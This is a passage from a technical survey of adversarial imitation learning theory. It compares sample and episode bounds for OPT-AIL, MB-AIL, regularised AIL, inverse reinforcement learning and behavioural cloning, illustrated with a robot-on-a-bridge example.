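Adding log C_R at most roughly doubles the logarithm, because completeness already requires F_h to contain a shifted copy of R_h. This makes C_F at least about as large as C_R, up to a factor of two in the accuracy of the cover. The reward class has a greater effect on C_F itself. On the bridge, a known reward needs only one Q-function per step, while a single unknown amount per step requires a two-parameter family at the first two steps.

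A larger reward class can also raise d, since the coefficient has to hold for every sequence of rewards from R. A designer who adds candidate rewards to avoid leaving out r⋆ therefore needs more demonstrations, and possibly many more episodes. MB-TAIL has no corresponding increase, because it already explores until its model predicts every bounded reward.

### What the theorem gives for linear models and tables

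In a linear Markov decision process with m features, the logarithms of C_R and C_F are both of order m, and the generalised eluder coefficient is of order Hm. Theorem 1 then requires order H²m/ε² demonstrations and

H⁴ · Hm · m / ε² = H⁵m²/ε²

episodes. BRIG, which had the best earlier rate in this setting, needs the same order of demonstrations and H⁴m³/ε² episodes. With H = 10, m = 100 and ε = 1, the formulas give 1 billion episodes for OPT-AIL and 10 billion for BRIG. With only five features, BRIG needs 1.25 million and OPT-AIL 2.5 million.

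The power of m probably differs because of the covariance bonus. This bonus contains an m-by-m matrix that changes as data arrive, so an analysis has to cover value functions with about m² free parameters. The Q-functions in OPT-AIL have only m weights per step, because OPT-AIL applies optimism when it chooses the weights and adds no bonus to the functions.

However, BRIG has a computational advantage because it evaluates policies by linear regression, which has an exact solution. The loss in OPT-AIL contains the maximum of Q_{h+1} over actions and is generally not convex in the weights, even for linear Q-functions. The theorem's ε_Q term includes any error in minimising this loss, but the theorem does not provide a method for keeping ε_Q small.

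In small problems, OPT-AIL's general guarantee requires more data than a guarantee designed for tables. A table is a linear model with one feature for each state-action pair, so m = |S||A|. For ten steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 1, the formulas give 40,000 demonstrations and 16 billion episodes for OPT-AIL, against about 3,200 and 40 million for MB-TAIL. Unlike OPT-AIL, MB-TAIL relies on the structure of the table and on a deterministic expert.

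For neural networks, Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest using published bounds on the covering number. But K also depends on d, and they give no value of d for any class of neural networks. If a network can fit the old paths perfectly while predicting almost anything elsewhere, as in the example with 1,000 separate buttons, d can be so large that the bound is useless in practice.

### Limits of the theorem and the 2026 extension

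Xu, Zhang and colleagues name Bellman completeness as a limitation. They cite newer reinforcement learning techniques that avoid it, but leave applying them to AIL for future work. They also note that OPT-AIL's bound of order H²/ε² on the number of demonstrations is worse than the H^(3/2)/ε known for tabular problems, and ask whether general function classes allow bounds that do not grow with the horizon. Li and colleagues obtained such horizon-free bounds in 2025 by learning a model of the dynamics. Zhou and colleagues reached rates of 1/ε in 2026 without such a model, but for a regularised objective. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also claim an improvement of order H over BC, but this comparison depends on which bound for BC one uses.

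The theorem also gives the same guarantee for a cloned initial policy as for a random one, although practitioners often clone the expert before improving the policy by AIL. Xu, Chen and colleagues observe that earlier analyses in this line of work all start from random policies and rewards, and they analyse pretraining for both the policy and the reward.

In May 2026 Xu, Zhang and four co-authors released an extended treatment, *Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*. PulseAugur's *New research advances adversarial imitation learning theory and practice*, a machine-written summary on a news aggregator, describes the paper's OPT-AIL as a framework for efficient online learning. Such a framework could naturally allow alternatives in the policy step, because MEX has a model-based form as well as one that learns Q-functions. In the model-based form, the hypotheses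 are models of the dynamics, and the estimation error is the negative log-likelihood of the observed transitions.

Carried over to AIL, this policy step would choose the model P that minimises

−Σ log P_h(s′ | s, a) − λ V⋆_P(r_k)

where the sum runs over all stored transitions and V⋆_P(r_k) is the best return achievable in the model under the current reward. The learner would then follow the policy that achieves this return in the model. The likelihood does not contain the reward, so its accuracy would need a union over models only, and log C_R could disappear from that part of the interaction bound. In place of Bellman completeness for every reward, the analysis would require the model class to contain the true dynamics. That can be a heavy requirement. For a robot that sees the bridge through a camera, the model has to predict the next image, including the movement of the water, while a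 Q-function only has to tell whether the robot is still on the bridge and which actions keep it there.

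## How fast the error can shrink: variance, regularisation and lower bounds

In most of the bounds so far, halving the target gap ε quadruples the data required. MB-TAIL needs only order 1/ε demonstrations, but it assumes a tabular state space and a deterministic expert. Papers from 2025 and 2026 prove faster rates for more general problems, either when returns vary little between episodes or when penalties on the policy and the reward are added to the objective. With penalties, the faster rate holds for the penalised objective but is lost when the bound is converted into one on the imitation gap.

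### Why 1/ε² is the usual rate

In the one-step task with two actions, suppose R contains the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert takes the first action with probability either 0.51 or 0.49, but the learner isn't told which. A learner that takes each action half the time has a worst-case gap of 0.01 in both cases. To do better in both, it has to use the demonstrations to distinguish the two experts. After 100 demonstrations, the expected number of first actions is 51 or 49, but the standard deviation is about 5. After 10,000, the expected number is 5,100 or 4,900, and the standard deviation is about 50. With ε in place of 0.01, the difference between the expected counts after N demonstrations grows like εN and the standard deviation like √N, so N must be of order 1/ε².

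A nearly deterministic expert is easier to identify. Suppose one candidate always takes the first action and the other takes the second action 1% of the time. Seeing the second action once rules out the first candidate, and the other candidate would almost certainly take it within 500 demonstrations. In this case, order 1/ε demonstrations are enough.

Bernstein's inequality covers both cases. For n independent quantities between 0 and 1 with variance σ², it bounds the error of their average, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

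√(2σ² log(2/δ)/n) + 2 log(2/δ)/(3n)

Hoeffding's inequality, which most of the earlier proofs use, ignores the variance σ² and so allows for its largest possible value, 1/4. With Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² + 1/ε samples. The second term is larger when σ² is below ε. Researchers call bounds that depend on the variance in this way second-order.

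### MB-AIL and its two variances

Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) prove second-order bounds for MB-AIL (model-based adversarial imitation learning). The algorithm chooses rewards as OPT-AIL does, but learns a model of the dynamics instead of a Q-function. In each round it plans optimistically, as described earlier, over the models in a class P whose log-likelihoods on the stored transitions are within about 4 log(K|P|/δ) of the best.

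The analysis assumes that the total reward of an episode is at most 1 and that the rewards and dynamics are the same at every step. R must contain the true reward and P the true dynamics, but Bellman completeness is not needed. Up to logarithms, the leading terms are

N: σ_E² log|R| / ε²

K: σ² d_E log|P| / ε²

The expert variance σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward in one episode, under whichever reward in R makes it largest. The variance σ² is the largest variance of the total reward in one episode over all rewards in R and all policies the planning step can return. Both are at most 1/4 on this scale.

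The three-step bridge shows the difference. Suppose the expert flips a coin at each step to choose its speed. Under the true reward, rescaled to 1/3 per roll, the expert's total reward is always 1, so its variance is 0. But if R also contains a reward that gives 1/3 only for rolling slowly, the total under that reward depends on the coin flips and has variance 3 × (1/3)² × 1/4 = 1/12. Adding candidate rewards can therefore raise σ_E² as well as log|R|. The planner can always return a deterministic policy, and the outcome of rolling is certain on this bridge, so σ² is 0. If gusts sometimes blow the robot into the river, σ² is positive, and so is the variance of an expert that always rolls slowly.

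The number d_E is an eluder dimension, which plays a similar role for models to that of the generalised eluder coefficient for Q-functions. It measures errors by the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state:

D(P, P⋆) = Σ over s′ of ( √P(s′) − √P⋆(s′) )²

If the true chance of a gust is 0.5 and a model estimates it as 0.6, D is about 0.010, close to the square of the error. If the true chance is 0 and the model estimates it as 0.1, D is about 0.103, close to the error itself. The likelihood test rules out models whose total D on the visited pairs exceeds order log|P|. A model with an error of 0.1 can therefore pass the test for about ten times as many visits when the true chance is 0.5 as when it is 0.

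### Where the interaction bound comes from

Li and colleagues adapt the policy-error proof from a 2024 analysis by Wang and three co-authors of reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. Let V be the value that the chosen model assigns to the next state. The error in its predicted average is at most of order

√(Var(V) · D) + D

where Var(V) is the variance of V under the true dynamics. Adding this over all steps and episodes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

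√( ΣVar(V) · ΣD ) + ΣD

The likelihood test and the eluder dimension keep ΣD to order d_E log|P|, apart from a few exceptional episodes that each contribute at most 1.

The variance sum explains why the horizon appears only in logarithms. Each random transition changes the return that the learner can still expect. These changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to no more than the variance of the whole return. A longer episode divides the same total variance among more steps. Over K episodes, ΣVar(V) is therefore of order Kσ², with a small correction because V comes from the model. The average error is then

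√(σ² d_E log|P| / K) + d_E log|P| / K

and setting this to ε gives the leading term for K.

The changing reward complicates this argument little, because the likelihood does not depend on the reward. By comparison, the number of episodes OPT-AIL needs grows like H² on this reward scale, though its measure of exploration difficulty differs from d_E. The order of the number of demonstrations MB-AIL needs improves on OPT-AIL's only by the factor σ_E². In linear mixture models with d features, Li and colleagues report that MB-AIL needs on the order of σ²d²/ε² episodes, lower than OGAP's order by a factor of H²d/σ².

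For an infinite model class, the theorem replaces |P| with a bracketing number, which is similar to a covering number, at accuracy 1/(KH|S|). If the class has few parameters, the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of states, but the theorem as stated does not cover continuous state spaces.

### What happens as the variance approaches zero

The full bounds contain terms that the leading ones leave out:

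N: σ_E² log|R| / ε² + log|R| / ε

K: [ 1 + σ² (d_E log|P| + log|R|) ] / ε² + (d_E log|P| + log|R|) / ε

When σ_E² is 0, the number of demonstrations falls to order log|R|/ε. The proof gives explicit constants for this part. It bounds the contribution of the demonstrations to the gap by

2√(2σ_E² log(4|R|/δ)/N) + 4 log(4|R|/δ)/(3N)

With 1,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, bringing this down to 0.01 takes the following numbers of demonstrations:

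| Expert variance σ_E² | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 1/4 (the maximum) | about 229,000 |
| 1/12 (the coin-flipping expert) | about 78,000 |
| 0.001 | about 3,200 |
| 0 | about 1,500 |

Most of the saving comes before the variance reaches zero, because below σ_E² = ε the slower term no longer dominates.

Even with σ² = 0, the 1 in the brackets keeps the number of episodes at order 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. The 1 comes from the no-regret reward learner, whose average regret shrinks like 1/√K however predictable the environment is. Li and colleagues recover the 1/ε rate by allowing the gap to exceed ε by the reward learner's optimisation error, but this only moves the slow term to the other side of the inequality. The 1 also omits a dependence on the reward class. If the learner chose among |R| candidates by multiplicative weights, as MWAL does, the 1/ε² term would become log|R|/ε².

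### Lower bounds and the hard instance

An upper bound gives an amount of data with which some algorithm succeeds, and a lower bound gives an amount below which no algorithm can succeed on every problem in some family. Li and colleagues build such a family from two hidden lists of signs, θ for the reward and μ for the dynamics.

Each episode starts in a random state s, which is a list of d_R plus and minus signs. The first action consists of a list of d_P signs and one separate sign. The closer the action's list matches μ, the more likely the agent is to stay in a state that gives a reward rather than fall into a failure state that gives none. It can't leave either state before the episode ends. The size of the reward depends on the separate sign and on how well s matches θ. The expert chooses the better sign only slightly more often than chance, so each demonstration gives little information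 about θ. Multiplying all rewards by a constant sets the variance. In this family, log|R| is of order d_R and log|P| is of order d_P.

If ε is below 1/(4d_R) and 1/(4d_P), and d_R is above 48, any algorithm that reaches a gap of ε with probability at least ½ needs at least order

N: σ_E² / ε²

K: σ² log²|P| exp(−N) / ε²

The expert's variance is between σ²/2 and σ² here, so the two variances are interchangeable. The bound on N depends on the variance, the accuracy and the horizon in the same way as MB-AIL's upper bound, but it lacks the factor log|R|. Li and colleagues suspect that this difference will be hard to remove. They report that no lower bound with an explicit factor log|R| is known for general algorithms, even in tabular problems. The theorem also requires N to be at least of order σ² log²|R|, but this term does not grow as ε shrinks.

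The factor exp(−N) arises because demonstrations can replace interaction. They contain the expert's actions, so a learner with enough of them can copy the expert without running any episodes. Any valid lower bound on K must therefore become trivial as N grows. The exponential form is typical of proofs that use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. By this inequality, a test between two environments errs with probability at least of order exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data they produce. This divergence grows in proportion to N.

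Li and colleagues conclude that, when demonstrations are few, MB-AIL uses as few episodes as possible, up to logarithmic factors. If N is a small constant, the lower bound is of order σ² log²|P|/ε². This matches the upper bound in linear mixture models, where d_E and log|P| are both of order d.

The two halves of the theorem together weaken this conclusion. A successful learner needs the number of demonstrations N to be at least of order σ²/ε². With σ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, that is order 4,000, and the factor exp(−4,000) makes the bound on K negligible. More generally, this requirement on N makes the bound on K at most of order N exp(−N) log²|P|, and N exp(−N) never exceeds 0.37. The theorem can therefore show that a successful learner needs order log²|P| episodes, but not that this number grows like 1/ε². Another term in the theorem contains the factor exp(−N/log²|P|), which decays more slowly,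 but that term is multiplied by ε² and also vanishes as ε shrinks.

The lower bound by Moulin and colleagues for imitation from states alone has no such factor and does grow like 1/ε², because the learner has no actions to copy.

### Penalties on both players

The slow term in MB-AIL that remains at zero variance comes from the reward learner. One way to speed up a no-regret method is to give its losses curvature. Zhou and colleagues do this for both players in Dually Regularized AIL, which learns Q-functions instead of a model. Their per-step rewards lie between −1 and 1, so returns are again of order H.

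The policy pays a penalty for moving away from a known reference policy π_ref. Let D(π) now stand for the expected sum over an episode of the divergences

KL( π_h(· | s) ‖ π_ref,h(· | s) ) = Σ over a of π_h(a | s) log( π_h(a | s) / π_ref,h(a | s) )

The reward pays a penalty on its squared size:

ψ(π, r) = (α/2) Σ over h of ( ω E_E[r_h²] + (1 − ω) E_π[r_h²] )

E_E and E_π are averages over the state-action pairs that the expert and the learner visit at step h, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The objective is

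L(π, r) = V(π_E, r) − V(π, r) − τ D(π_E) + τ D(π) − ψ(π, r)

The policy learner minimises L, while the reward learner maximises it. When α = τ = 0, this is the usual AIL game. With a uniform reference policy, the divergence penalty becomes the bonus for random behaviour that GAIL uses.

Part of the reward penalty depends on where the learner goes, so the policy step trains on r + α(1 − ω)r²/2 rather than r alone. The extra term slightly raises the learner's incentive to visit places with very high or very low rewards. The algorithm estimates Q-functions by regression, adds an exploration bonus and chooses actions with probability proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/τ). It then runs one episode and updates the reward by mirror descent.

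### How curvature squares an error

Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 0.09, and the learner overestimates the first by 0.1. Without a penalty, it chooses the first action and loses 0.09. With a penalty, τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference, the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.455, and the learner takes it with probability 0.505. The learner's loss in the penalised objective is 0.0025. If we halve both the overestimate and the difference between the actions, the loss without the penalty halves to 0.045, but the penalised loss falls to a quarter, about 0.0006.

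The penalised objective is flat at its best policy, so a small move away from that policy lowers the objective by almost nothing to first order. Zhou and colleagues show that an error e in the Q-function lowers it by at most about e²/(2τ) in a single step. As in the analysis of OAL, estimation errors that shrink like 1/√k add up to order √K over K episodes, but their squares add up to only about log K. The average policy error is therefore of order 1/K rather than 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors.

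The penalty on the reward works similarly. For one state-action pair, let x be the difference between the expert's and the learner's visit frequencies. Without a penalty, the best reward between −1 and 1 is 1 if x is positive and −1 if it is negative. An error of e in the estimate of x can give the reward the wrong sign, which lowers the objective by up to 2|e|. With a penalty of αr²/2, the best reward is x/α, provided it lies in the allowed range, and the same error lowers the objective by e²/(2α). With N demonstrations, e is of order 1/√N, so this loss is of order 1/(αN).

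As explained earlier, the proof has to control the noise for all pairs of rewards at once. For one such pair, let E be their average squared difference on the data and ℓ the logarithm of the covering number of the reward class. The noise is of order √(Eℓ/N), and

√(Eℓ/N) ≤ αE/4 + ℓ/(αN)

The curvature of the penalty adds a negative term to E that cancels the first part, leaving only terms of order 1/N. This resembles the proof for OPT-AIL, where the squared Bellman errors cancel. Zhou and colleagues use half of the curvature for the cancellation and the other half to keep the reward updates stable.

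### The 1/K + 1/N theorem

Let π̄ be the mixture of the K policies and r̄ the average of the K rewards. The theorem bounds the saddle-point gap

max over r in R of L(π̄, r) − min over π of L(π, r̄)

This is 0 only if neither player can improve by changing its choice alone. For a convex reward class, ω = ½ and α at most 1, the bound is of order

(H/α) [ log C_R / N + (d_R + log C_R) / K ] + H⁵ d_F log C_F / (τK)

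up to logarithms. Here d_R and d_F are eluder dimensions of the reward class and the Q-class, C_R is a covering number of the reward class, and C_F is one that covers the Q-functions and the exploration bonuses. The result also needs Bellman completeness for every reward in R. For fixed α and τ, the gap shrinks like 1/K + 1/N, even if the expert is stochastic and returns vary widely. The part with τ has the same order as the best comparable result for a fixed, known reward, so the moving reward does not slow down the policy learning.

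### What the theorem means for the imitation gap

A small saddle-point gap does not by itself make the learner a good imitator, because the solution of the penalised game is generally not the expert. In the two-action task, let the true reward be (1, 0) and suppose the expert always takes the first action. With a uniform reference policy, α = 2, ω = ½ and rewards between −1 and 1, the reward learner's best response to a policy that takes the first action with probability p gives it a value of (1 − p)/(1 + p). The learner minimises this value plus its own divergence penalty. With unlimited data, the exact solutions are:

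| τ | Probability of the first action | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The imitation gap in each row is bias that more data cannot remove. Zhou and colleagues state that their rates do not carry over directly to the unpenalised objective, because a rate for that objective must also account for this bias and for the dependence on α and τ.

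We can do this accounting with the full bound. Let g be the saddle-point gap. If the learner copied the expert exactly, L would be −ψ, which is never positive, so the minimum over π in the definition of g is at most 0. If r⋆ is in R, it follows that L(π̄, r⋆) ≤ g. Writing out L and using ψ ≤ αH/2 gives

V(π_E, r⋆) − V(π̄, r⋆) ≤ g + αH/2 + τ D(π_E)

To keep each bias term at order ε, we can set α = ε/H and τ = ε/D(π_E). The theorem then makes g at most of order ε if

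N: H² log C_R / ε²

K: [ H² (d_R + log C_R) + H⁵ D(π_E) d_F log C_F ] / ε²

Both requirements are back to 1/ε². Halving ε doubles the data once through the 1/ε in the theorem and again because α and τ must also be halved. The number of demonstrations required is of the same order as for OPT-AIL. With a uniform reference and |A| actions, D(π_E) can be as large as H log|A|. The number of episodes required then grows like H⁶, compared with H⁴ for OPT-AIL, though the two bounds use different complexity measures. A reference close to the expert makes D(π_E) smaller and reduces the number of episodes. Behavioural cloning could supply one, but D(π_E) is infinite if the clone gives zero probability to any action the expert takes.

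Keeping α fixed does not save demonstrations either. Suppose R also contains c·r⋆ for every c between 0 and 1. Applying the same argument to c·r⋆ and choosing the best c gives, for small g and τ,

V(π_E, r⋆) − V(π̄, r⋆) ≤ √( 2αH ( g + τ D(π_E) ) )

Even if we ignore the term with τ, an imitation gap of ε now requires g to be of order ε²/(αH). By the theorem, order H² log C_R/ε² demonstrations are enough for this, and α cancels. The penalised gap is roughly the square of the imitation gap, so a rate of 1/N for the penalised gap corresponds to 1/√N for the imitation gap.

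These calculations show what the theorem guarantees, but the algorithm may do better on particular problems. In the table above, for example, the bias falls much faster than τ. In the worst case, however, no choice of penalties can remove the 1/ε² factor from the number of demonstrations needed, because the lower bound of order σ_E²/ε² applies to every algorithm.

### A 1/N rate for inverse reinforcement learning

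Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also obtain an error of order 1/N for stochastic experts. They study a game with an entropy bonus of weight τ on the policy and no penalty on the reward. The rewards are linear, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), with d known features. The learner can compute the best policy for any w, so the analysis counts only demonstrations. If Φ_E is the expert's expected vector of feature totals and V⋆(w) is the best achievable return plus entropy bonus, the game reduces to finding the w that minimises

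V⋆(w) − w · Φ_E

with the average over the N demonstrations in place of Φ_E.

Minimising this loss brings the learner's trajectory distribution as close as possible to the expert's in KL divergence. In a one-step task, the best policy for w is π_w(a) = exp((w · φ(a) − V⋆(w))/τ), so V⋆(w) − w · φ(a) = −τ log π_w(a). Averaged over the expert's actions, the left side is the loss and the right side is τ times the KL divergence from the expert to π_w, plus a constant. The same relation holds for whole trajectories in multi-step tasks, because the extra terms from random transitions average to zero.

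The 1/N rate again comes from curvature. Using the demonstrations in place of Φ_E tilts the loss by a slope of order 1/√N. If the loss curves upward in every direction, with curvature at least λ, the tilt moves the minimiser by order 1/(λ√N) and raises the true loss by order 1/(λN). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature changes slowly enough for this argument to hold at finite N. Once N passes a threshold, the divergence from the expert exceeds that of the best policy in the class by at most order

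d⋆ log(1/δ) / (τN)

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N². The effective dimension d⋆ compares the spread of the expert's feature totals with the curvature. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is optimal for some w in the class, including the entropy bonus, then d⋆ = τd and the bound becomes d/N up to the logarithm. The same theorem gives a rate of order d⋆/N for the squared error in w, measured in units of the local curvature. The curvature condition fails if different weights lead to the same behaviour, as with features that only shape the reward, but the analysis extends to this case by treating such weights as equivalent.

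The squared error in w has a lower bound of order τd/N, so the rate is the best possible in the deterministic, realizable case, even for an estimator that already knows the expert's weights approximately. When the dynamics are random, d⋆ can exceed τd, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is then both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

Their result measures divergence between trajectory distributions, which is also a squared quantity. Suppose an expert takes the first of two actions with probability 0.7, and the learner fits this probability to N demonstrations. The average divergence is about 1/(2N), while under the reward (1, 0) the learner's return typically differs from the expert's by √(0.21/N):

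| Demonstrations | KL divergence | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0046 |

If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds the imitation gap by √(KL/2). A KL divergence of order d/N then gives a gap of order √(d/N), so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of d/ε² demonstrations.

For rewards inside the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the gap can also be bounded directly through the game, without matching whole trajectories. The entropy bonus adds no bias if the expert itself maximises reward plus entropy, as they assume in the realizable case. An expert that always takes the best action does not satisfy this assumption exactly, so the bound then compares the learner with the closest policy that some reward in the class can produce.

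## Whether learning a reward improves on behavioural cloning

Under the bounds so far, AIL can need millions of practice episodes, while behavioural cloning needs none. The usual argument for using AIL anyway is that a clone's small mistakes grow into large losses over a long episode. Newer analyses of cloning have weakened this argument. Unless stated otherwise, each step's reward again lies between 0 and 1.

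### Compounding errors

Ross and Bagnell gave the standard analysis of cloning in 2010. Suppose a clone picks a wrong action with probability e at each step, measured in the states that the expert visits. If the clone makes its first mistake at step t and earns nothing from then on, it loses H − t + 1. Its expected loss is

He + (H − 1)e(1 − e) + … + e(1 − e)^(H−1)

which is at most about H²e/2. On a bridge that takes 100 steps to cross, a clone with e = 0.001 loses 4.9 on average. On a bridge of 200 steps it loses 18.8, almost four times as much. If the robot could climb out of the river immediately after each mistake, it would lose only about 0.1 and 0.2. This growth of the loss with the square of the horizon is known as compounding error.

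Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the size of e after N demonstrations for problems with finitely many states. If the expert is deterministic, the clone can copy every action it has seen, so it errs only in states that are missing from the demonstrations at that step. A state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the error, which never exceeds 0.37/N. Summing over the states gives an e of order |S|/N and a gap of order |S|H²/N.

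No other learner can improve on this order in the worst case without knowing more about the environment. In the hard problem that Rajaraman and colleagues construct, the expert's action draws the next state at random, and every other action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. Most states are rare, each with probability 1/(N + 1) at each step. For any rare state and step, the N demonstrations miss that state at that step more than a third of the time, and the learner then has to guess the expert's action. The bound also holds for a learner that runs N episodes and asks the expert what to do in each state, as DAgger does. Departing from the expert's action doesn't help such a learner, because it then learns nothing useful in the rest of the episode.

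This construction is stronger evidence than Ross and Bagnell's example, which shows how much a policy with error rate e can lose. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that one demonstration is enough to clone the expert perfectly in that example, so cloning would not produce such a policy. However, Rajaraman and colleagues' bounds let the expert follow a different rule at every step, so seeing the expert's action in a state at step 3 gives no information about its action in the same state at step 4.

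### How AIL can correct actions it has never seen

A learner that knows the dynamics can sometimes work out the missing actions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, study a method called TV-AIL, which chooses the policy that minimises

Σ over h, s, a of | d_h(s, a) − d̂_E,h(s, a) |

where d̂_E,h(s, a) is the fraction of demonstrations that contain the pair at step h. This is the AIL game with a reward class that contains every function with values between −1 and 1. The expert is deterministic. A standard proof adds up the errors in these fractions over all steps, which gives a gap of order H√(|S|/N). With fewer demonstrations than states, this bound is no better than H.

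On a special class of problems, Xu and colleagues prove a gap of order min(1, √(|S|/N)) instead. The horizon does not appear, and even one demonstration keeps the loss to about one step's reward out of a possible H. The class has these properties:

- Every state is either good or bad.
- In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and can lead to any of the good states.
- Every other action in a good state earns 0 and leads to a bad state.
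- Bad states earn 0 and lead only to bad states.

For example, suppose the bridge has two lanes, the robot has only one speed, and an episode lasts two steps. The robot starts in either lane with equal probability. Rolling moves it to either lane with equal probability, and turning drops it into the river. Both of the two demonstrations start in the left lane. At the second step, one is in the left lane and the other in the right. Neither shows what the expert does in the right lane at the first step. A clone that chooses at random in that situation falls in a quarter of all episodes and loses 2 each time, so its gap is 0.5.

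TV-AIL can infer the missing action from the second step. Let β be the probability that the robot rolls in the right lane at the first step. The mismatch at the first step is the same for every β, because the demonstrations contain neither action in the right lane at that step. At the second step, the robot is in each lane with probability (1 + β)/4 and in the river with probability (1 − β)/2. The corresponding fractions in the demonstrations are ½, ½ and 0. If the robot rolls in both lanes at the second step, the mismatch there is 1 − β. This is smallest when β = 1, so TV-AIL always rolls in the right lane at the first step.

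The general proof is called stage-coupled because it works backward from step H − 1, using the mismatch at later steps to determine earlier actions. The expert's action is always among the actions with the smallest mismatch at the current step. Any other action moves probability to bad states, which the demonstrations never contain, and so increases the mismatch at every later step. TV-AIL therefore takes the expert's action in every good state at the first H − 1 steps. No later mismatch determines the last action, so the learner may get it wrong. This reduces the total reward by at most 1, and the average reduction is of order √(|S|/N).

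Xu and colleagues tested this in a problem with 19 good states, one bad state and a single demonstration. At a horizon of 1,000, TV-AIL's gap was 0.71 and cloning's was 998.87. TV-AIL's gap stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 as the horizon varied from 100 to 2,000. They found a similar contrast on a simulated hopping robot. These experiments used approximate optimisation, and the theorem for approximate solutions is weaker because it adds a term to the bound. That term is proportional to the optimisation error divided by the learner's smallest probability of moving from one good state to another, so rarely visited states can make the term large.

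The advantage depends on mistakes changing which states the agent visits later. Xu and colleagues also consider problems in which the agent stays in its initial state whatever it does, and only the expert's action earns a reward. Later states then contain no information about earlier actions, and TV-AIL's worst-case gap is again of order H√(|S|/N).

Cloning does better than TV-AIL in such problems. Suppose a one-step task has two equally likely initial states, and four of ten demonstrations start in the first. TV-AIL can learn a policy that takes the expert's action there only 80% of the time, because this matches the observed fraction of 0.4 exactly and the policy's total mismatch is no larger than the expert's. Its gap is then 0.1. The demonstrations cover both states, so a cloned policy takes the expert's action in each and has a gap of 0. Over H steps, a cloned policy errs only in episodes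 that start in a state missing from the demonstrations, so its gap is of order |S|H/N. With 20 states, H = 100 and N = 2,000, the gap is of order 1 for cloning and 10 for TV-AIL.

### What the log-loss analysis changed

TV-AIL's advantage over cloning looks large partly because the cloning bounds are for separate policies at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning for any finite policy class Π that contains the expert's policy. Their log loss is the negative of the sum of log-probabilities that BC maximises. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the expert is deterministic, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

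8 log(2|Π|/δ)/N

On the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations are therefore enough, whatever the horizon. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the bound on the gap is H times as large, so it grows linearly with the horizon as long as log|Π| does not grow with H.

The proof treats each demonstration as one sample from the expert's distribution over whole trajectories. The dynamics contribute the same factor to a trajectory's probability under every policy, so minimising log loss is maximum likelihood estimation of this distribution. A classical result then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N.

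The proof then converts this distance into a bound on the lost reward. Suppose we follow the expert for an episode and sample an action from the learner in every state. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. If we follow the learner instead, ρ stays the same, because both are in the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's without an extra factor of H. The learner loses no reward in an episode without disagreement and at most the total reward in any other, so the gap is at most ρ when the total is at most 1.

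The older analysis was too pessimistic because it allowed for a policy that does a lot of damage and is also hard to rule out from demonstrations, and these two worst cases cannot occur together. Suppose a policy is wrong 0.1% of the time at each of 100 steps. If its mistakes are spread over different episodes, it errs in almost 10% of episodes and loses 4.9 on average on the 100-step bridge, but there is a more than 99% chance that 50 demonstrations contain an action that contradicts it. If all its mistakes fall in the same 0.1% of episodes, it loses only 0.1 on average, but ruling it out as reliably takes about 5,000 demonstrations.

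For a stochastic expert, ρ is no longer useful, since even two copies of an expert that flips coins disagree. Foster and colleagues instead add up V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a) over an episode, where V_h(s) is the expert's average value in state s and Q_h(s, a) is its value after taking action a. This sum averages 0 under the expert, and its average under the learner is the imitation gap. Its variance under the expert is

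σ_E² = Σ over h of E[ (V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a))² ]

Two distributions that are close in Hellinger distance cannot give very different averages to a quantity with small variance. For a total reward of at most 1, this leads to a requirement of order

σ_E² log|Π| / ε² + log|Π| / ε

demonstrations, up to logarithms. The hardest part of the proof is to control the sum's size under the learner, whose trajectories can be unusual. Foster and colleagues do this by cutting trajectories off before the sum grows too large.

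This variance includes only the randomness in the expert's choices, measured under the true reward. An expert that always rolls slowly has σ_E² = 0, even if gusts sometimes blow it into the river. An expert that flips a coin between two equally good speeds on a calm bridge also has σ_E² = 0. The variance in MB-AIL's bound also includes the randomness from the gusts, and it is computed for the worst-case reward in R. Cloning can therefore have a rate of 1/ε in random environments where MB-AIL's bound contains a 1/ε² term.

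When σ_E² is positive, the slower rate is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues construct problems in which every learner has a gap of at least order √(σ_E²/N) with probability at least 1/8. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved a rate close to 1/N for cloning stochastic experts, but only for the gap averaged over many sets of demonstrations. In that average, clones that do better than the expert offset clones that do worse. A user with only one set of demonstrations does not benefit from this offset.

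### Why interaction became harder to justify

The H² in the older bounds was a main reason to use methods such as DAgger. For a deterministic expert, DAgger's bound is of order μH log|Π|/N, where μ is the largest loss of reward from a single wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. When μ is about 1, the bound grows linearly with H. Log-loss cloning now has a bound of order H log|Π|/N for every μ, without querying the expert.

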